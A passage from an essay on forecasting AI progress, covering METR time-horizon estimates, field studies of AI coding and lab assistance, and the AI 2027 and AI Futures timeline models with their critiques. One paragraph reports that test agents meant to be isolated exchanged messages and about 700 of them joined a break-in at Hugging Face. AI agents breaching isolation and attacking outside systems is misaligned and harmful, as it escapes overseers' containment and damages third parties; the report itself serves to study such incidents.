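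Errors in the lengths of tasks also matter. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths estimated without a timed attempt are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many whose times are too high, which inflates the time horizons of the best systems. To estimate the effect, METR added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no errors. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

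| Method | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks and correction together | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The correction is very uncertain. For leading models, METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

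The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public machine learning problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Claude Opus 4.5. Leaked answers could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) made a similar complaint about METR's earlier set, which contained only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours.

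METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and most of the alternative methods gave results within its published ranges. Growth is also rapid under the lowest estimate in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to that level in 346 days implies a doubling time of about 143 days, still shorter than the trend's seven months. But the estimate is also below the eight-hour ceiling, so Claude Opus 4.6 alone wasn't enough to refute the plateau.

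Errors in the level of time horizons usually matter less to a long-range forecast than errors in the shape of the curve. If every time horizon were half as long as METR reports and doubled every four months, the forecast date of any milestone would be four months later. In one of Moss's scenarios, a stricter definition of 80% success cut time horizons to about a tenth but delayed a distant milestone only from June 2030 to April 2031. If the curve levels off instead of continuing to grow, the milestone could never arrive.

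### Why equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's standard method assumes that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate this relationship:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − β × f(log₂(t))

This is METR's equation with an added function, f, which converts human working time, t, into difficulty for an AI. In METR's method, f is a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, provided that longer tasks never became easier on average. They found that f was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI systems.

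A small improvement could therefore move a system across most of the flat region. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the bend improved predictions for tasks left out of the fit on all 12 accuracy measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of this gain in accuracy came from systems of about GPT-4's generation, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

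Some of the growth before 2025 therefore reflects a smaller gain in ability than the multiples suggest. The flat region can't explain the rapid growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it in February 2025 with a time horizon of an hour.

Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. They point out that METR estimates time horizons without using release dates, so its method doesn't build in the trend. When they plotted their own estimates of ability on a suitable scale, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

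Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks much longer than a day. If difficulty levels off again in that range, time horizons could jump from days to weeks after only a small improvement in AI. If it rises more steeply, time horizons could seem to stall while ability kept rising at the same pace. A forecaster could mistake either the jump or the stall for a change in the speed of AI progress.

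### Goodman's riddle

Ge and colleagues say that data alone can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

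Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since that depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green". Trend charts raise a similar difficulty. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is a steep curve on an ordinary one, so the rule "choose the straightest line" picks out a forecast only after somebody has chosen the scale.

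Goodman's answer was to project the categories people have already used successfully in many predictions, such as "green". This gives us a reason to reject a contrived rule such as "time horizons double every seven months until next June and then shrink". It doesn't help us choose between an exponential and a sigmoid, because people have long used both successfully, the sigmoid most famously for epidemics. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know something about what drives the growth and what could stop it. For evidence beyond METR's data, Ge and colleagues cited the history of reasoning models, and Alexander cited forecasts that developers can keep building data centres at the current rate for another few years.

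## What a benchmark trend says about the world

Forecasting AI's effects from a trend takes two steps. The first is to predict a score. For example, a forecaster might extend METR's chart and conclude that by a certain year AI systems will complete month-long software tasks half the time. The second is to predict what happens when the score gets that high. To conclude that software companies will then need fewer programmers, the forecaster has to know how such a score would affect those companies, which the chart doesn't show.

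Part of the difficulty is construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what we want to measure. Someone could predict a learner's score on a driving theory test to within a point and still not know whether she can park. For a measure such as the time horizon, Nguyen and Fithian ask whether the tasks represent real work, whether human working time means the same thing for every task, whether that time predicts AI success, and whether equal increases mean equal gains.

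On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans strongly predicts AI success overall. But METR found a low correlation between the two on tasks that involve understanding video, and Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results by Mertens and colleagues (2026) for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real work, which many of METR's critics dispute.

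Even a perfect measure of programming ability wouldn't be enough to predict how much software people will get, because someone also has to decide what to build, check it and release it. Several field studies have measured how much AI's ability still adds to output when these steps are included.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. (Developers from the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.) The tools were autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone. This was the estimated effect of adopting all three:

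| Output per developer | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, from people or AI. If AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A and nothing else changes, the next stage's output grows by:

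growth factor = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%, and σ is how easily extra input can replace effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| Increase in code | Increase at the next stage |
|---|---|
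| 2-fold | 1.21-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.26-fold |
| Unlimited | 1.26-fold |

While people still review and release software, doubling the amount of code brings most of the possible gain. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict years of exponential growth in coding but still be wrong to expect much more software. If AI could also do the reviewing and releasing, this limit would disappear, so the model is compatible with a long period of modest effects followed by a very large one. We couldn't predict when that change would come from a benchmark that tests only coding.

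Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four sites. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be making more of a difference.

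The study covers tools from 2022 to early 2026, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It appeared in May 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from it whether newer agents get more code through the later stages.

#### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year, with AI's help. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

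Some of this increase would have happened anyway. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output, in the same month, of coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. This comparison gave their main estimate, an increase by a factor of 1.46. Two other methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice.

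People may respond to a target by changing what they count, but the researchers found little sign of this. Pull requests got larger, whereas we would expect them to get smaller if developers had been splitting up their work. However, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. In terms of Demirer's model, the company relieved a bottleneck by using AI at a later stage. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often as a result, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

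METR's time horizon rose about 12-fold in the year to February 2026. Over roughly the same period, output per developer at this company doubled. The two numbers have different units and needn't match, but a forecaster who knew the first in advance could not have calculated the second from it.

He and colleagues tried to estimate how much each new model had contributed, using the release dates of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested the method by adding an imaginary release in August 2025, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. August was a poor choice, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out that month. Still, developers were using AI more and more as better models arrived, so the data aren't enough to separate the two causes. The data also don't cover any model newer than Opus 4.6.

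The researchers consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited AI use and had a lot of new code. In projects begun since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects, output rose by 12%, which could have been due to chance. METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, also involved mature projects.

### Beginners in a laboratory

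By 2025 language models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, which led to fears that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether they could help with similar but harmless laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without a teacher. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

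Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts had predicted 27% and superforecasters 12%.

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how far the beginners would get, but they may not have been wrong about how much AI would help. Their forecasts imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

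Hong and colleagues suggest the written tests are misleading because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. 40% of the participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

The participants mostly used models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3 generation, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. There seems to be no comparable trial with 2026 models. Newer models may guide beginners better, so the result is a poor basis for judging today's risk.

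### Agents that attempt research

In many benchmarks of AI research, a system has to improve a number that a computer can check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a researcher's job. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI use and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

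They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken equipment settings, but their judgement was much worse. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the flawed design. Both finished hours ahead of their original schedule, with more than half their AI budget unspent. A benchmark with a fixed goal would have missed most of these failures, because its designer has already decided what is worth doing and when it is done.

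Twelve of the study's coauthors had made predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, so the rejections weren't a surprise. But they were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered that question expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the work. Two of the study's leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for arguing that AI's effects will come slowly. The researchers published the reviews so that others could judge them. They also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures.

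*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that nearly all such tests used older models. It also gives scores from one test of scientific work, on which Claude Opus 4.8 gets 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. The developers reported the last two scores themselves. This is a huge improvement on a benchmark, but we would need another experiment like Kirgis's to learn whether the new models also have better research judgement. *Into the Unknown* (2026) does test newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on open research questions. However, it uses GPT-6 Astra to grade them, so the quality of the grades depends on that model's own judgement of research.

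### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think capability curves are the wrong thing to watch. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the spread of those products, first among early adopters and then among organisations that change how they work. Testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. In a later guide on AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society, with both benefits and risks arriving when people deploy AI.

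Surveys of businesses give this view some support, although their estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that, with firms weighted by their number of employees, the share had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. But *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that, on a newer Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. We can't join these figures into a single trend because the question and the weighting differ.

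Other surveys give much higher numbers. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, where 69% of the firms used some form of AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% adoption among people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated AI into their main operations. A forecast that "most firms will use AI" could therefore have already come true or still be far from it, depending on the survey.

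The executives' answers about results are more informative. Of those surveyed, 89% said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity from 2023 to 2025, and on average they expected a gain of just 1.4% over the following three years. Executives may not know how AI affects their firm's productivity, and they answered in the winter before the 2026 models.

According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This commitment is helpful, though people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general".

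### Effects that came sooner than expected

Forecasts of AI revenue were too low, which suggests that adoption is not always slower than capability would imply. Forecasters in the AI 2025 survey expected about half of what the leading companies were earning by the end of that year. Even Anthropic, which had every reason to be optimistic about its sales, badly underestimated them. Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, roughly tripling in three months.

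Revenue also has a construct validity problem, because it measures what customers pay, not what they gain. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. An AI company's income can therefore grow much faster than its customers' output. This helps explain how AI revenue can reach record levels while some executives see no effect on productivity.

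Harm can also come before adoption. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In an investigation published that August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is evidence against the idea that risks begin only at deployment, unless a test with a route to the internet counts as deployment. Anyone who was counting on slow adoption for time to prepare had less time than they thought. We can't call this a measured forecasting error, though, since most forecasting exercises covered scores and dates rather than incidents like this.

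### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Ege Erdil, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the limits of extrapolation, thinks people expect too little of AI when they judge by what it can do now. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules, shortly before systems that learn from data made this false. Others later described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fitted the systems of the 2010s but not the ones that write and program. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do omits programming, mathematics and answering questions.

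Erdil's main target is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation runs roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automating them would be worth the cost in 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On these, costs fall by 15%, which raises productivity by 17.6%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

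The arithmetic is correct, but the first two numbers describe the AI of the early 2020s. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation were worthwhile for 60% of those, the same formula would give 6.3%. Erdil would expect changes of that kind over ten years, because AI will learn to do tasks that it can't do at all today.

For such tasks he prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows that a system with its resources can do them. He argues that developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Finding one might take as little computing power as they have already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, or as much as 10^45, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over those 15 factors of ten. Developers should cover about three of them by 2030, which gives a 20% chance,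 and he halves this to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 is too low, because developers can also make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The criticism is stronger than the alternative. The even spread is a guess, and putting most of the probability near the upper limit would give a far smaller number from the same facts. Also, people expected too little in all of Erdil's examples. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955, by contrast, looked beyond what machines could do at the time and was decades too early.

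Erdil and Narayanan disagree less about the evidence than about what kind of bottleneck remains. If the bottleneck is that people must review code, then an AI that reviews well removes it, and the slow effects of 2025 are a bad guide to 2030. Other bottlenecks aren't tasks that AI could learn. App stores filled up with new programs, but people didn't spend more time using them, and a better programmer, human or AI, can't give customers more time.

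### Which height of the line matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone can take the second step at all. The supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that nobody knows how high a trend line has to go before an AI can kill everyone, and that the only way to find out is to build the system. It adds that a new algorithm might make the measure irrelevant before the line gets that high. For these reasons, the book avoids predicting when such a system will arrive.

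In the field studies, people who knew the technology well expected too much from beginners using AI in a laboratory and too little from AI agents doing research engineering. Since the errors went in both directions, a forecaster can't correct for them by always adjusting the same way.

Their claim is much less convincing for effects that have already begun. A forecaster who wants to predict next year's revenue or the number of new apps can extrapolate from past figures without using the benchmark. She can also use past data to estimate roughly how revenue or app numbers move with benchmark scores, as long as the relationship doesn't change. Neither method works for an event that has never happened.

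Uncertainty about how capable an AI must be to become dangerous is no reason for comfort. Anyone who says today's systems are safely below that level is also claiming to know roughly where it is. Yudkowsky and Soares base their warning on arguments about what a much more capable AI would do, which don't depend on any date.

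## Models and scenarios that combine trends with judgement

A forecaster who uses a trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive has to decide how high the trend must go and, usually, whether its pace will change. The best-known quantitative forecasts express these choices as numbers in a model. Readers can replace a number they disagree with and see how the date changes, but they can easily forget how many of the numbers are guesses.

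### Biological anchors

The oldest models of this kind compare computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a brain, not just to run one. She estimated this for the algorithms of the time, reduced it each year to allow for better ones, and projected the price of computing and the largest sum a developer would spend. AI becomes affordable when:

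spending ÷ price per operation ≥ operations required

Cotra had data on past computing prices and past improvements in algorithms, but nobody had measured how many operations would be required. She used several "anchors", ranging from the operations a brain performs while a child grows up (about 10^24) to those performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history (about 10^41), and chose how much weight to give each. This gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Two years later she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of such AI.

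Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a later model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Its original forecast was 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this family of forecasts has a surprisingly good record, but the only one of these dates to have passed is Moravec's 2010, which was wrong.

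### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of the year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the story, estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of the company's computing budget.

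The simpler of their two methods starts from a measurement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic then had to decide how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's middle estimate was ten years of human work and Jurkovic's was six weeks. For the doubling time they chose 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure and its faster recent one. They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case n doublings take:

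total time = first doubling time × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

These are the resulting waits, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Required time horizon | Doublings | Every doubling 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (250 working hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (20,000 working hours) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. For Lifland's ten-year requirement, this gives a date of around mid-2031 if doubling times stay constant and mid-2028 if they shorten. The full model, with his middle estimates, gave September 2028 and January 2027. These dates are between one and a half and nearly three years earlier because the model assumes that AI would increasingly speed up its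 own development, an assumption for which there was very little data.

The second method relied on judgement even more. It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and added time for each remaining gap between those problems and a real job. Lifland allowed six months for AI to learn to work without feedback, for example, and five and a half months for gaps nobody had thought of. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch allowed 18 and 15 months for the same two gaps. Their median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

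*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A respondent in the same discussion accepts that people once thought chess would require general intelligence, but replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding.

### A curve that reaches infinity

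In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model and its code. The strongest objection was to the model's shortening doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

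A curve can be a useful approximation over a short period even if it eventually gives absurd results, as titotal accepts. But the 10% figure was a guess, and the original model included no uncertainty about it.

The model also fitted the past poorly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of AI's help with research. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI had sped up progress in algorithms by 3% to 30%. For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but instead of this curve, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal then fitted two other curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

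titotal also found that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" hadn't come from the model at all. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier, while the model used 10%. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the curve fit less well. Lifland compared the graph with simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that it didn't represent them.

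Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for shortening doublings, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They didn't accept titotal's main conclusion, arguing that a forecast has to include important factors even where data are lacking, and that theirs was still the least bad model available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data.

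Leaving a factor out amounts to guessing that it has no effect, so Lifland and Kokotajlo had good reason to include AI's help with research. But a guess doesn't become more reliable when it is put into a simulation. titotal's objections show that the model was weak evidence for superhuman coders in 2027, but they don't show that such coders are far away. Of the six curves titotal drew to illustrate possible futures, five reached Jurkovic's six-week requirement by 2031, and the sixth never did.

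Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed another mistake, in how the code estimated AI's help with research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. They had meant the extra speed (the multiplier minus one) to grow exponentially, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier at the halfway point should be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting this made the model's median date about nine months later.

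### The AI Futures Model

The group released a new model in December 2025. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace all the human coders at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo and colleagues still extrapolate METR's time horizon and guess the value at which AI reaches this milestone. But they relate the time horizon to "effective compute" instead of to the date. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. In the model, the time horizon therefore grows more slowly if companies buy chips more slowly, and faster if AI speeds up research.

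Later stages of the model cover the period after coding is automated. They depend on how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments well, and on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows researchers. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that only some of the model's inputs come from data and "the rest are intuitive guesses".

With Lifland's middle estimates, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the version of the old one with shortening doublings. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this approximate breakdown:

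| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Revised estimates, mostly about the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for limited computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Time horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than the forecasters had expected, but this accounted for only about seven months of the five years. They say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

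They also adjust the results by hand. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for a possible shortage of training data. An earlier adjustment had probably improved his forecast. In April 2025, one version of the old model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and published 2030, which he later thought looked closer to right.

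### How high the line must go

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give the reason as "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". A simplified calculation shows how much such a choice matters. It starts from a time horizon of 16 hours, counts a work-year as 2,000 hours and assumes a constant doubling time:

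| Required time horizon | Doublings | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.0 | 16 months | 28 months |
| One work-year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work-years | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |
| Ten work-years | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |

Kokotajlo's change shortens the forecast by 6 months if the doubling time is four months, and by 11 if it is seven. The doubling time matters more here, since raising it from four months to seven adds 21 months even with the one-year requirement. But Lifland's original 80% range for the requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years, a span of almost 14 doublings, which would take 55 months at four months each.

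The forecast also depends on the required success rate. The lower bound for Claude Mythos was 16 hours at 50% success, but the AI Futures Model uses 80%, at which Mythos managed about three hours. Starting from three hours instead of 16 adds about ten months to the forecast at the faster pace and 17 at the slower one.

By August 2026 the group had become less comfortable with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now give most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially:

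months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, roughly his lower limit, the wait would be 44 months.

The required value is easier to estimate for uplift than for a time horizon, but the present value is harder to measure. Much of the evidence for rapid growth comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. METR's first trial found that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time. Lifland and colleagues point out that a steady bias wouldn't change the growth rate much, which is true if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. But if the real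 uplift at the time of the first survey was close to 1, we can learn very little from the growth rate calculated from the surveys.

Kokotajlo became more confident because extrapolating time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him almost the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge they may still have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three forecasters had each handled one method without consulting the others.

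### Grading the story

*AI 2027* was specific enough for its authors to check its predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how fast each measured quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. It estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Most of the story's descriptions were accurate, such as AI agents that were impressive but unreliable. However, the story put one of the leading companies three to nine months ahead, while in fact they were within about two months of each other.

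The grade for time horizons shows how misleading the faulty graph could be. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical path from the model itself, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph.

The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. To keep these from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for using the lower figure, though an outside grader would still have been better.

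In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from dropping older predictions and splitting one prediction into two. Their largest error was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI, a mistake that forecasters in the AI 2025 survey also made. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this.

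Lifland and Kokotajlo use the grade as a separate forecasting method. In the story, the rapid takeoff begins about 20 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin after 31 months, in late 2027 instead of early 2027. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the start to mid-2028. This method works only if the story is right about everything except its speed.

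Members of the group also have a good record on shorter forecasts. Lifland (2026) reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that Kokotajlo and two colleagues came 41st, 10th and 16th among just over 400 people in the AI 2025 survey. These rankings show skill at predicting benchmarks and revenue a year ahead, but they don't test the required time horizon or AI's effect on research.

### How the medians moved

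Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, list their past median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026:

| When forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
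| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

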